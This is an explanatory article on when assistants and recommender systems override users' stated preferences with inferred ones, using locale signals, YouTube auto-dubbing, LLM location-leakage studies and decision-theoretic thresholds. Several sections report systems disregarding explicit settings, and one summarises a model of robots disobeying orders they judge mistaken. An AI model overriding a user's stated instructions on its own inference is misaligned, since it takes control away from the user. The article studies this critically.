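# When AI assistants should override stated preferences with preferences inferred from context

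## What it means to override a stated preference

A digital assistant or recommender system overrides a stated preference when it acts on a conflicting preference that it inferred from context. People state preferences by choosing a setting, writing an instruction or asking for something. The software infers others from circumstances and behaviour, such as where a person is, what they click on and what they said in earlier conversations. Most of the time, the stated and inferred preferences agree or concern different matters.

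A user travelling in Berlin has set her assistant to English. She asks where she can buy a rain jacket, and the assistant answers in German, with prices in euros from shops near her hotel.

A developer reported a fault like this in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Response language uses location rather than matching question*. The developer's assistant answered from a stock of mostly English documents. Its prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) contained one line placing the visitor in Montreal and another telling the model to answer in the language of the question. The assistant gave good answers to English questions, but in French. The developer then cut the prompt down to two lines, one on location and one on language. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still answered English questions in German when the location was Switzerland. The larger GPT-4o answered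 in the right language, and so did the small model once the instruction explicitly named English. GPT-4o mini is long out of date, but the case is useful because nobody had decided that location should outrank language. The model simply gave too much weight to the line about location.

### Stated and inferred preferences

A stated preference is one the user has expressed deliberately, through a setting, a standing instruction or a request. A context signal is information the user did not offer as a preference, such as location, device type, time of use, clicks or past chats. An inferred preference is the system's guess from such signals about what the user wants. Technical papers usually call stated preferences explicit and inferred ones implicit. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of assistants that adapt to individual users, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that a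 system can use an explicit preference as it stands but has to derive an implicit one from behaviour or contextual cues. They add that explicit preferences are informative but sparse, which is why designers rely so heavily on inference.

Economists have long distinguished stated preferences from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes known weaknesses in both. People misreport what they want and are swayed by the wording of a question, but their choices can also mislead, because people act irrationally and a recommender system may have shaped the behaviour it learns from. Inferred preferences in software are a looser category than revealed preferences, since they can rest on facts such as a user being in Berlin, which reveals at most a choice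 to go there.

The line between stating a preference and hinting at one is gradual. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested language models on four ways of expressing a preference: a direct statement, a mention mixed in with other context, a stylistic cue, and feedback on an experience. It classed the last two as implicit. For example, someone who complains that last night's restaurant was too loud suggests a preference for quiet restaurants without giving an instruction. The models followed preferences less well when users expressed them less directly, and the drop was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In doubtful cases, a workable test is whether the user made the remark so that the assistant would act on it.

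A language setting may reflect an inferred preference rather than a stated one. According to OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*, the product detects and matches the language of the browser or device unless the user picks one from the menu. So two people may both have ChatGPT running in English when only one of them chose it. Replacing English with a better guess overrides a stated preference only if the user chose English, as the traveller in Berlin did.

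### Four kinds of statement

A setting is a choice among options that a designer wrote in advance. It is precise and it lasts, but its reach can be unclear: a language setting might govern the menus only, or the answers as well. (In the Berlin example it governs both.)

A standing instruction, such as "always give me metric units", is in the user's own words and is meant to apply to future conversations until the user changes it. ChatGPT's custom instructions are a familiar example. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance from the user, whereas memory develops across conversations. ChatGPT's "saved memories" include details that users asked it to remember and others that it saved unprompted because they seemed useful. Only the details users asked it to remember count as statements here, although both kinds may appear in the same list.

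A user's current request is the most specific and most recent statement of what she wants. If a traveller has set her assistant to English but types "answer this one in German", the assistant should answer in German. This doesn't override her setting in any way that matters, because she made the exception herself.

Declared facts differ from the rest of the group because they are not preferences and may be false. If someone enters an age of 19 and a system estimates that they are 15, the system is disputing a fact, whereas no evidence could show that the traveller did not select English. But people usually declare facts to get the treatment that goes with them, so a service that disbelieves a declared age withholds what the person wanted, as it would by ignoring a setting.

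### Gap-filling, interpretation and lapse

An assistant can override a stated preference only if the user has stated one that applies to the situation. Much of the assistant behavior that people complain about or like is not an override, because the user stated no such preference.

In the jacket answer, the use of German overrides the user's setting, while the euro prices only fill a gap, since she never said anything about currency or shops. Euro prices are also what she needs, because she is getting wet in Berlin. OpenAI illustrates memory with a similar case of gap-filling, in which a known location or diet can refine a search for restaurants. Gap-filling can still go wrong. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models decide, for each earlier conversation, whether to apply or suppress the preference it reveals. Suppression is correct when the preference is irrelevant,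 inappropriate or at odds with what the user is after. For example, a vegetarian who asks what to cook for her visiting father may not want a vegetarian menu. An assistant that assumes she does has made a bad guess, but it hasn't overridden anything she said.

Interpretation means choosing among the things a request could mean. If the traveller asks for last night's football scores, her location favours one sport and her American phone favours another, and either reading fits her words. Delegated tasks leave more room for interpretation. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to target or what kinds of transaction are allowed, so the agent has to use its discretion. Kolt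 notes that interpretation can sometimes mean departing from explicit instructions, which makes it hard to distinguish from an override. One rough test is whether the user, if shown the assistant's reading, would agree that it was what they meant. If they would say that they had asked for something else, that suggests an override.

A stated preference can also lapse. Suppose a user told an assistant in March to plan her meals around marathon training, and in June she mentions that she ran the race on Sunday. Dropping the training diet respects her instruction because its purpose is over. This is a preference revision implied by an event. If she had written "stop planning for the marathon", the revision would have been announced. Memory systems can handle both kinds. In the designs that Xu and colleagues survey, the system adds each new piece of information as an entry, merges it with an old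 one, uses it to revise what is out of date, or discards it.

An implied lapse is itself an inference, so a designer who lets a system drop an instruction whenever the user's behaviour drifts away from it is letting the system override stated preferences. The marathon instruction lapsed because the race ended the reason for it, whereas a trip to Berlin doesn't end a user's reason for reading English.

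### How statements and signals reach the software

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, work mainly by prediction. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that almost every social media platform estimates how likely a user is to engage with each available item and ranks the items accordingly. In the notes to the May 2026 release of its feed code, X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, or roughly $\sum_i w_i P(\text{action}_i)$, where the actions include replying and reposting, and the company chooses the weights $w_i$. The inputs include topics the user follows. In such a system, a stated interest is typically one of many predictors of behaviour, and the ranking has to follow it only if engineers add a rule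 requiring that.

Assistants built on language models receive nearly everything as text. Their memory commonly consists of short written notes. When a request comes in, software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI's *How does reference saved memories work* compares this to custom instructions, in that relevant information from past chats may be added to new ones. The model may therefore read "answer in English", "the user is in Berlin" and "the user once asked about German lessons" as neighbouring sentences. Labels and training can lead the model to treat these sentences differently, but their form alone does not, as the developer with the Montreal visitor discovered.

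### A statement as evidence and as instruction

When the traveller set her assistant to English, she gave it both evidence about what she wants and an instruction to follow. Usually, the assistant would do the same thing whether it treated the setting as evidence or as an instruction. The two conflict when other evidence strongly suggests that she wants something else, and much of the disagreement over overrides is about which should count for more.

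Stated preferences are useful but incomplete evidence of what people want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had listed with the articles they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they read most was on their list, which is only moderately higher than the 62% found when the lists were shuffled. The overlap between listed categories and most-read categories (shared categories divided by all categories in either set) averaged 0.23, against 0.16 after shuffling. A recommender that showed people only what they had listed would miss much of what they read. It would also wrongly treat the list as exclusive, since someone who lists politics as an interest has not ruled out sport.

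Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what follows if an order is treated purely as evidence. In their model a person knows what she values, which a set of numbers $\theta$ represents, and the robot does not. She gives orders that are usually good for her but not always: the probability that she orders action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(a;\theta)/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the action's value to her and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The robot uses her orders to estimate $\theta$, then takes whichever action looks best. The authors define its autonomy advantage as

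$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})],$$

where $R$ is the reward to the person. They prove that for an ideal robot with a correct model $\Delta$ is never negative. The ordered action is always among the robot's options, so it departs from the order only when it expects her to gain. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs.

This argument depends on the robot's model of the person being correct. If the model lacks something she cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that follows orders. The traveller might want English because she is forwarding the answers to a friend in London, and a system whose model leaves out forwarding cannot take that into account. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, systems should err on the side of obedience. Their case for obedience still rests on evidence about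 what the person wants, because the reward depends on what the robot does and on $\theta$, not on whether the person asked for it. On this view, the remaining question is where to set the override threshold, which is the probability above which acting on a guess has a higher expected reward than following the statement.

Philosophers have debated the same point about requests between people. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, argues that a request gives a reason only by conveying information. If someone asks for the salt, the reason to pass it is that they want it, and anyone who had learned this another way would have the same reason. Weltman admits that almost nobody likes this account. David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) defends the opposing view with an example: a colleague has no reason to read Enoch's mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest them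 until Enoch creates one by asking. Part of Weltman's reply concerns insincere requests. Suppose someone is paid $5 to ask Val for a book they do not want. On Enoch's account, the request gives Val no reason unless the speaker intends it to. Weltman thinks an unsuspecting Val does have a reason to hand over the book, because as far as Val can tell, somebody wants it.

If we apply their accounts to software, which neither philosopher does, Weltman's implies that a good enough inference can fully replace a setting, while Enoch's implies that the setting contributes something no inference can supply.

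Medicine has had to choose between these positions. When patients cannot decide for themselves, relatives often have to guess what they would have wanted, and they guess wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Earp and colleagues, proposed using a language model trained on a patient's own emails, posts and records instead. They write that one way to respect a patient's autonomy is to "get the right answer"; their critics hold that the means matter too. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, rank a wish the patient actually expressed above even a highly accurate prediction, partly because the expressed wish is better evidence. They also draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who consider advance directives (written instructions for future care)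 "performative, not merely evidentiary", because writing one is making a decision and predicting a patient's wishes is not.

The comparison with software is imperfect. Few people think about a language setting as carefully as they might about life support, so the setting carries less authority. But unlike the unconscious patient, the traveller can say what they want if asked.

For AI agents that act on someone's behalf, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) supports the view that a stated preference has authority. Two agents can reach the same harmless result when only one of them stayed within what the user authorized, and a test that scores outcomes will not tell them apart. The other agent damages the user's trust and sense of control. In the Berlin example, the traveller might read German perfectly well and find the jacket. The German answer then did her no harm if her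 setting was only evidence of what she wanted, but if the setting was an instruction, the assistant still failed to follow it.

The case is harder when the inference is probably right. Suppose a user has set her assistant to English, but for a month she has pasted every answer into a translator and read the German. Someone who treats the setting as evidence of what she wants will want the assistant to switch to German, while someone who treats it as an instruction will want the assistant to keep using English or ask whether she would like to change the setting.

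## How locale, device and behaviour become guesses about a user

Software can usually detect a user's circumstances more reliably than it can infer what she wants. A phone can locate itself in Berlin to within a few metres, but inferring that its owner wants to read German requires an assumption about people in Berlin. Many wrong guesses come from assumptions like this rather than from bad measurement.

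A signal is useful only if people who show it want something different from people who don't. Suppose that 55% of people asking a question on a phone want a short answer, and 50% of people on a laptop do. Even identifying phones perfectly would then barely help a system predict who wants a short answer.

### Four signals of locale

A locale is the set of conventions that go with a language and region. These include number and date formats, sorting order, units of measurement and the choice between 12- and 24-hour time, according to *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web*, a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Users might find these too tedious to set one by one, so services guess them, mostly from four signals.

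Services estimate a user's location by looking up the IP address of her internet connection in a database that matches ranges of addresses to countries and cities. This locates the point where her traffic reaches the public internet, which may not be where she is. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through a server that may be abroad, and the service receives that server's address instead of hers. Carriers often route a roaming traveller's data through her home network, so a phone on an American plan may appear to be in the US when it is in Berlin, until it joins the hotel's wifi.

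The Accept-Language header is a list of languages, such as "fr-CA" for Canadian French, that a browser sends when it requests a page. The list often isn't a preference the user stated. According to *Accept-Language*, a reference page for web developers, browsers fill it in from the language of their own menus, and users rarely change it. The page calls the header a hint for servers that can't determine the language another way, such as from a web address the user explicitly chose.

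Whoever sets up a device chooses the region in its operating system. That setting can stay unchanged for years after the user moves abroad, and on an internet café's computer it is the café's choice rather than the user's. GPS is the most accurate of the four for location, if the user lets an app read it, but it gives no information about language beyond what the location suggests.

These signals can easily disagree, as some invented cases show:

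| User | IP address | Browser header | System region | GPS | Wants to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American visiting Berlin, on hotel wifi | Germany | English | US | Berlin | English |
| Turkish engineer, ten years in Berlin | Germany | Turkish | Turkey | Berlin | German for work, Turkish for news |
| Spaniard in Madrid, using a Dutch VPN server | Netherlands | Spanish | Spain | Madrid | Spanish |
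| Catalan speaker in Barcelona, phone still in Spanish | Spain | Spanish | Spain | Barcelona | Catalan |

The browser header gives the right language for the American and the Spaniard, but no single language suits the engineer all day. For the Catalan speaker, all four signals wrongly point to Spanish, so agreement between signals is weaker evidence than it looks. Search Engine Land used Catalonia to test AI search because two languages share the territory. Even the words a person types can mislead. Google Translate identified a Catalan phrase about Saint George's traditions as Occitan, a related language.

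W3C's *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header* warns sites against determining a user's locale from the header alone, because this may restrict her to choices she dislikes. On a first visit, the header may be a good starting point for guessing regional settings until the user states a preference, provided that she can change the language.

When a guess goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which signal caused it. In *Wrong language*, a thread on Cloudflare's community forum, someone from Kazakhstan blamed WARP, a Cloudflare app that reroutes internet traffic, because Google placed them in Poland. Changing the location settings in Windows seems to have helped. In another thread, *I live in Wales but speak English. ChatGPT is confused*, a user with English settings asked a question aloud in English and saw it appear in Welsh. A reply pointed out that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition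 model, has a known tendency to label English as Welsh, so the user's location may not have been the cause.

### Dubbing and translation that users did not ask for

The best-documented recent case of a service choosing the wrong language is YouTube's automatic dubbing, which translates a video's speech and replaces the speaker with a synthetic voice. YouTube formally launched it in December 2024, and viewers in Germany began to hear German voices over English videos. *YouTube auto-dubbing*, an article on the German technology site heise online, reported that YouTube ignored both its own language and location settings and the operating system's language. It concluded that Google appeared to rely entirely on the IP address, though this was an outsider's inference. Viewers could switch each video back to its original soundtrack, but even paying subscribers could not turn dubbing off permanently.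 Some users said that YouTube remembered the switch, but in heise's tests it did not.

The marketing news site PPC Land collected similar complaints in *youtube expands automatic dubbing despite viewer concerns over missing opt out* (2025). A Brazilian who watches videos in English kept having to switch off Portuguese dubs. The only workaround PPC Land found was to switch YouTube's whole interface to English. This seems to conflict with heise's finding that the interface language made no difference. YouTube may have changed the system between the two reports or run it differently by country.

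YouTube also translated titles. PPC Land's *youtube users complain about forced auto translation* describes a July 2025 complaint from a user who saw the English title "Are There Any Non-Woke Operating Systems?" turned into a Polish question about operating systems that do not need waking up. YouTube's support account said that creators decide whether to add translations, and suggested changing the language setting. The user replied that other videos would then be translated instead. YouTube then explained that it uses "signals" to match a video's language to the viewer. PPC Land lists these as language settings, location and recent viewing. A viewer with an English interface could still get another language if their viewing suggested that they understood it.

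On 4 February 2026, YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* announced a fix, a Preferred Language setting, and said that the default otherwise comes from watch history. Google's *Watch videos in your preferred language* explains that videos keep their original audio if it is in one of the user's chosen languages, and that the setting also covers titles and descriptions. The setting is separate from the app's language and location.

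This solves the problem for the Brazilian, who can list both Portuguese and English. But Corbett (2026) reported in November, in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube*, that viewers still can't opt out completely and that YouTube dubs videos in unlisted languages by default. Someone who likes Korean videos with subtitles has to list Korean as a preferred language, even if they don't speak it.

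Before February 2026, it was debatable whether YouTube was overriding a stated preference. A viewer who set the interface to English had arguably not stated a preference about soundtracks. Repeatedly switching the same channel back to English was stronger evidence of one, but the system treated each switch as a request about one video. The new setting lets viewers state the preference in advance, so playing a German dub of an English video to a viewer who had listed English would now clearly override that choice.

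As evidence that auto dubbing is popular, YouTube says that more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube's chief executive had earlier attributed over 40% of watch time on videos with dubbed audio to viewers choosing a dubbed language. These figures are weak evidence of what viewers want, because someone who sits through a dub that plays by default may like it or may not have found the menu. Meta's version is opt-in for creators, and its viewers can select "Don't translate".

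X went through a similar sequence more quickly. In spring 2026 it began translating posts automatically with Grok, its AI model. Readers complained of mangled idioms and asked for an off switch. PiunikaWeb's *can you turn off auto translate on x* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed suggestion to list every language the user knows in the settings. VOI, an Indonesian news site, gave similar advice and a further step if Indonesian posts still appeared in English. Social Media Today reported that when the feature was extended worldwide, X's head of product said people who prefer the original language can always turn translation off. By 8 April users could turn it off, but only one language at a time.

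Google Search made a different mistake by inferring too much from a setting. Someone who wants menus in Vietnamese may also read English well, but a user who had set Google's display language to Vietnamese found that clicking some English results opened a Google Translate version of the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Investigating Search Clicks Leading To Translated Results* (2025) quotes a Google representative who said the company was investigating, and a later update says the fault may already have been fixed.

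### Location in a language model's prompt

Language models also guess a user's language from their location. *Response language uses location rather than matching question* reports that an assistant answered a Montreal visitor in French. Its developer had seen the same fault with several countries, and reported that the answer always came in the country's main language.

Consumer products show a similar fault. For *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues sent the English prompt "Give me todays news" to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through VPN servers in 18 countries, three times a day for six days in February 2026. They used private browsing windows and collected 972 answers. All three products sometimes replied in the local language. The paper describes this behaviour as inconsistent but does not report how often it occurred. Location is relevant to which news stories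 an assistant chooses, but not to the language it answers in.

Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured what happens when location has no bearing on the request at all. They gave five models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, paired with each of 193 countries. An answer counted as "leakage" if it named the user's country or something directly derived from it. One model, told that the user was in Kiribati, wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. The researchers supplied the country in a profile block before the request, in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), or in both:

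| Model | System prompt | Profile block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. The system prompt's instruction to "avoid being generic" may have encouraged some local references, but four of the five models leaked more with the profile block, which had no such instruction. When the profile listed the location as "Unknown", Llama's rate still rose to between 0.5% and 2.9%, and models wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

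A metaphor about Kiribati suggests that a model may use a fact simply because the fact is in the prompt. It doesn't override a stated preference, because the user hadn't stated one about where to set the metaphor. Newer models may be better at avoiding this, but when Col and Chan tried to train the two smallest models not to do it, the training made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen worse.

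### What a device reveals

A website can usually detect the operating system, the browser, the window size and whether the screen responds to touch. Some of these details help determine the layout, since a wide table won't fit on a phone. They are less reliable as evidence about the user. Someone on a phone isn't necessarily in a hurry, since people also read novels on their phones in bed. An expensive device is weak evidence that its user will pay more, because her employer may have chosen it. Even the type of device can be unclear, since a narrow window on a large monitor can look like a tablet. An assistant has good reason to format its answers for a small screen, but screen size is a poor reason to shorten them if the user has asked for detail.

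The history on a shared device can belong to several people. If a father watches cycling and his daughter watches cartoons on the same account, a profile that blends the two fits neither. Separate profiles help only when people remember to switch. Sharing also makes stated preferences less reliable, because the person who set the family tablet to Spanish may not be the one using it now.

### Clicks, skips and viewing time

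Behaviour supplies far more data than settings do, but most of it is ambiguous. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants using more than a million social-media events, covering 200 synthetic users over 30 days. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each synthetic history from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests.

Only about 5% of the signals were explicit, including likes, follows and comments, few of which are instructions. Nearly 64% of events were skips. A user may skip a post because she dislikes it, is busy or is scrolling fast. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from a single skip, and counted skips as dislike only when many similar ones came close together.

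They were cautious about positive signals as well. Each explicit event in favour of a supposed preference earned one point and each implicit event half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. On that scale, an interest that showed only in lingering views would need about a hundred of them. Short-term interests needed just three points, because they have less time to build up. The researchers tuned these numbers to their own data, so other systems can't simply copy them, but they show how little one click should count for. (Clicks can also diverge from what people write down as their interests, as the news-recommender study found.)

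Time of use is even harder to interpret. Repeated requests at 3 a.m. might come from a night-shift worker, someone who can't sleep, or a traveller whose account is still set to their home time zone. In the traveller's case, the system has already guessed the locale wrong.

### Inferring attributes from text

Past chats reveal things that clicks don't, because people describe their lives while asking for help with something else. Someone who writes "colour", mentions half term and asks about GCSE options is probably a parent in Britain. Language models learn to make that connection from their training text, without anyone programming it. But the same details would also fit a teacher, or an American writing a novel set in Leeds. And when someone translates a letter for her grandmother, the concerns in the chat are her grandmother's.

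Jiang and colleagues tested several inferences of this sort, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that their makers have since superseded. The models worked from users' histories across social media, chatbots and a calendar:

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Recommend something local after the user has moved city without saying so | 47–70% |
| Answer a question in a way that serves an unstated motivation | 42–66% |
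| Handle a task that needs a personal fact the user never gave | 47–89% |

The last task tests whether a model acknowledges that information is missing or makes something up. Scores for the user who moved differ in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests only about 30 cases, so the difference between 50% for most models and 70% for the best may be partly luck. Models did much worse at ranking posts by how well each would serve an unstated motivation, scoring between 6 and 24 out of 100.

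The figures for unstated motivations need care because GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped to build the user profiles and inferred most of these motivations from patterns of hashtags. A high score therefore means that a model agreed with the benchmark's inferences, which no real person confirmed. GPT-5.5 got the top score of 66%, perhaps partly because it was marked against its own guesses. The test also can't measure how well models guess race, gender or sexual orientation, because the researchers assigned those at random. Some services also estimate a user's age from behavioural signals, and a wrong guess there has more serious consequences.

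### How quickly the evidence ages

Even an accurate inference can go out of date. Jiang and colleagues traced 1,554 sustained trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category of interest. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of them. Interest was growing in another 8% and fading in 13%, while about 1% were brief bursts. A system that assumed every interest would continue would be right most of the time, but it would miss those that were already fading within a month.

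An interest that looks steady for 30 days may be gone within a year. Pooling the histories of similar people could also hide changes in an individual, or create apparent changes that no individual went through. The percentages suggest that preferences change at different speeds, but they are a less reliable estimate of how many will last.

Models had trouble detecting when a short-term interest had ended. The best configuration relied on the outdated preference in 26% of cases. The worst, which stored short facts and retrieved those most similar to the question, did so in 51%. Retrieval by similarity works poorly here because a note about planning a cruise matches a question about holidays just as well after the cruise as before it.

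One common remedy is to let evidence fade. If an observation is $a$ days old and the designer picks a half-life of $h$ days, it gets the weight

$$w = 2^{-a/h}.$$

With a half-life of 30 days, a click from 90 days ago counts for one-eighth as much as a click today. This works tolerably for general interests but badly for particular facts. The formula would discount a nut allergy the user mentioned in spring and give almost full weight to her Berlin hotel on the morning after she flew home. Jiang and colleagues argue that memory should also record evidence against a preference and the conditions under which it stops applying, which in the hotel example would be the checkout date.

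## How strong an inference must be to outweigh a statement

An inference can be more likely right than wrong and still be too weak to justify overriding a stated preference. How strong it must be depends on how much each possible mistake would harm the user.

### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the inference is right, meaning that the user now wants what the system inferred instead of what she stated. If the system overrides her statement when the inference is wrong, her loss is $a$. If it obeys her statement when the inference is right, her loss is $b$. Correct decisions cause no loss.

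Overriding is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)a$. Obeying is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $pb$. Overriding has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)a < pb \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; a < p(a+b) \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The last fraction is the override threshold. For example, if a wrong override is nine times as bad as wrong obedience, then $a=9$, $b=1$ and the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters, so neither has to be measured in money or any other particular unit.

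An assistant can usually also ask. Suppose a question costs the user $c=0.5$ in time and attention, and that her answer is always correct. Obeying beats asking when $pb < c$, which means $p < c/b = 0.5$. Overriding beats asking when $(1-p)a < c$, which means $p > 1 - c/a \approx 0.944$. Between those two values, the assistant should ask. With the same illustrative costs:

| $p$ | Obey | Ask | Override | Cheapest |
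|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.30 | Obey |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.70 | Ask |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 | Override |

At $p=0.92$, an assistant should ask if it can and override if it can't. The choice between obeying and overriding is hardest at $p=0.9$, where both have an expected loss of 0.9, so asking is never worthwhile if the question itself causes a loss greater than 0.9.

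In decision theory, a question's value of information is how much its answer is expected to improve a decision. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents estimate this value for each candidate question and ask only if it outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no such value if no possible answer would change what the agent does.

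So far, the calculation treats a statement only as evidence of what the user wants. If a statement is also an instruction, we can add a loss $d$ for disregarding it, which applies even when the inference is right. The expected loss from overriding is then $(1-p)a + d$. With $d=0.2$, the upper threshold rises from 0.944 to about 0.967. If $d$ is at least as large as $c$, the loss from asking, then asking is better than overriding for any $p$ below 1. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about when to override, because they differ on how bad it is to be ignored compared with being interrupted.

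### How much evidence it takes

A high threshold is hard to reach when most statements are still accurate. Suppose 5% of statements of a certain kind are out of date, and a signal is ten times likelier when the statement is out of date than when it is current. That factor of ten is the signal's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 10 = \frac{10}{19}, \qquad p = \frac{10}{29} \approx 0.34.$$

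If 50 of 1,000 users have an out-of-date setting, and the signal appears for 40% of them and 4% of the other 950, then it appears for 20 users whose setting is out of date and 38 whose setting is fine.

A probability of 0.944 corresponds to odds of 17 to 1. To raise the odds from 1 to 19 to that level, the signal would need a likelihood ratio of $17 \times 19 = 323$. It would need a ratio of 19 even to justify asking a question.

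Several weaker signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Two independent signals with ratios of 10 each would have a combined ratio of 100, raising $p$ to 84%. An IP address in Berlin and a GPS reading in Berlin are not independent, because both follow from the user being in Berlin. Once the system has one, the other adds almost no evidence about whether she wants German, so multiplying their ratios would greatly overstate the evidence.

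The starting figure matters just as much. If half of the language settings on ten-year-old accounts were out of date, a ratio of 17 would be enough to override such a setting. If only one in a thousand requests typed a minute ago no longer reflected what the user wanted, overriding such a request would take a ratio of about 17,000. An assistant therefore has good reason to require much stronger evidence to override a fresh request than an old setting.

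### The traveller in Berlin and a ticket she cannot return

The costs of 9 and 1 are reasonable for the traveller in Berlin. She chose English, so she can almost certainly read it, and an English answer would cost her little even if she now preferred German. A German answer might be useless to her. The likelihood ratios below are guesses, and the 5% base rate is again illustrative:

| What the system knows | Likelihood ratio | $p$ | Cheapest choice |
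|---|---|---|---|
| She is on hotel wifi in Berlin | 1 | 5% | Obey |
| She has lived in Berlin for two years | 10 | 34% | Obey |
| For a month she has translated every answer into German | 100 | 84% | Ask |

The hotel wifi gets a ratio of 1 because people whose English setting is out of date are probably no more likely to visit Berlin than anyone else. The month of translating is much better evidence, but she could be translating for a German colleague, and asking her would settle it.

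Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a refundable fare to London. She picked the cheapest ticket on recent trips, so the agent infers that she would prefer a non-refundable fare that costs €60 less. If the inference is right and the agent obeys her anyway, she overpays by €60. If the inference is wrong and the agent overrides her, suppose she loses €300 on average, because she had a reason to ask for a refundable fare. The agent should therefore override her without asking only if the probability that its inference is right is above $300/360$, or about 0.83.

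If a question takes €1 worth of her time, the agent should obey her stated preference when the probability that the inferred one is correct is below 1.7%, override it when that probability is above 99.7%, and ask her in between. Raising the probability from 5% to 99.7% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5,700. A few past bookings aren't strong enough evidence for that, so in practice the agent should ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests stronger warnings or additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

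When a mistake is easy to reverse, acting first can be better than asking. If she could undo a wrong override with one tap, counted as a loss of 0.4, the threshold would fall to $0.4/1.4$, or about 0.29, and a question counted as a loss of 0.5 would never be worthwhile. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that allows for such corrections. It keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean, simulates how she would respond to a question or an action, and picks whichever has the higher expected value. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting corrections, while the other methods needed more.

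An override is easy to undo only if the user notices it, can find the control and doesn't have to repeat the correction. Some YouTube viewers had to restore the original soundtrack separately for each video. A designer who counts only the single tap needed to undo an override will set the threshold for overriding a statement too low.

### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

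The rule with two thresholds goes back at least to 1999, when Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to interfaces in which either the user or the software can start an action. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar and drafted an appointment when the probability was high, asked the user first when it was middling, and did nothing when it was low.

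Horvitz assigned a utility $u$ to each of four outcomes: the system acts ($A$) or does not ($\neg A$), and the user has the goal ($G$) or does not ($\neg G$). Setting the expected utilities of acting and not acting equal gives his threshold $p^*$:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

The numerator is $a$, the user's loss from unwanted action, and the second bracket in the denominator is $b$, her loss from unwanted inaction, so this is the same formula. The threshold should therefore change with circumstances. It rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and falls when she is in a hurry, because she loses more if the system fails to help.

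His twelve principles include weighing the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty, using dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter most, and letting users start or stop a service directly. They also include doing less, but doing it correctly, when in doubt. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. An assistant in Berlin could follow the same principle by answering in English and giving the German words to look for on the shop's signs.

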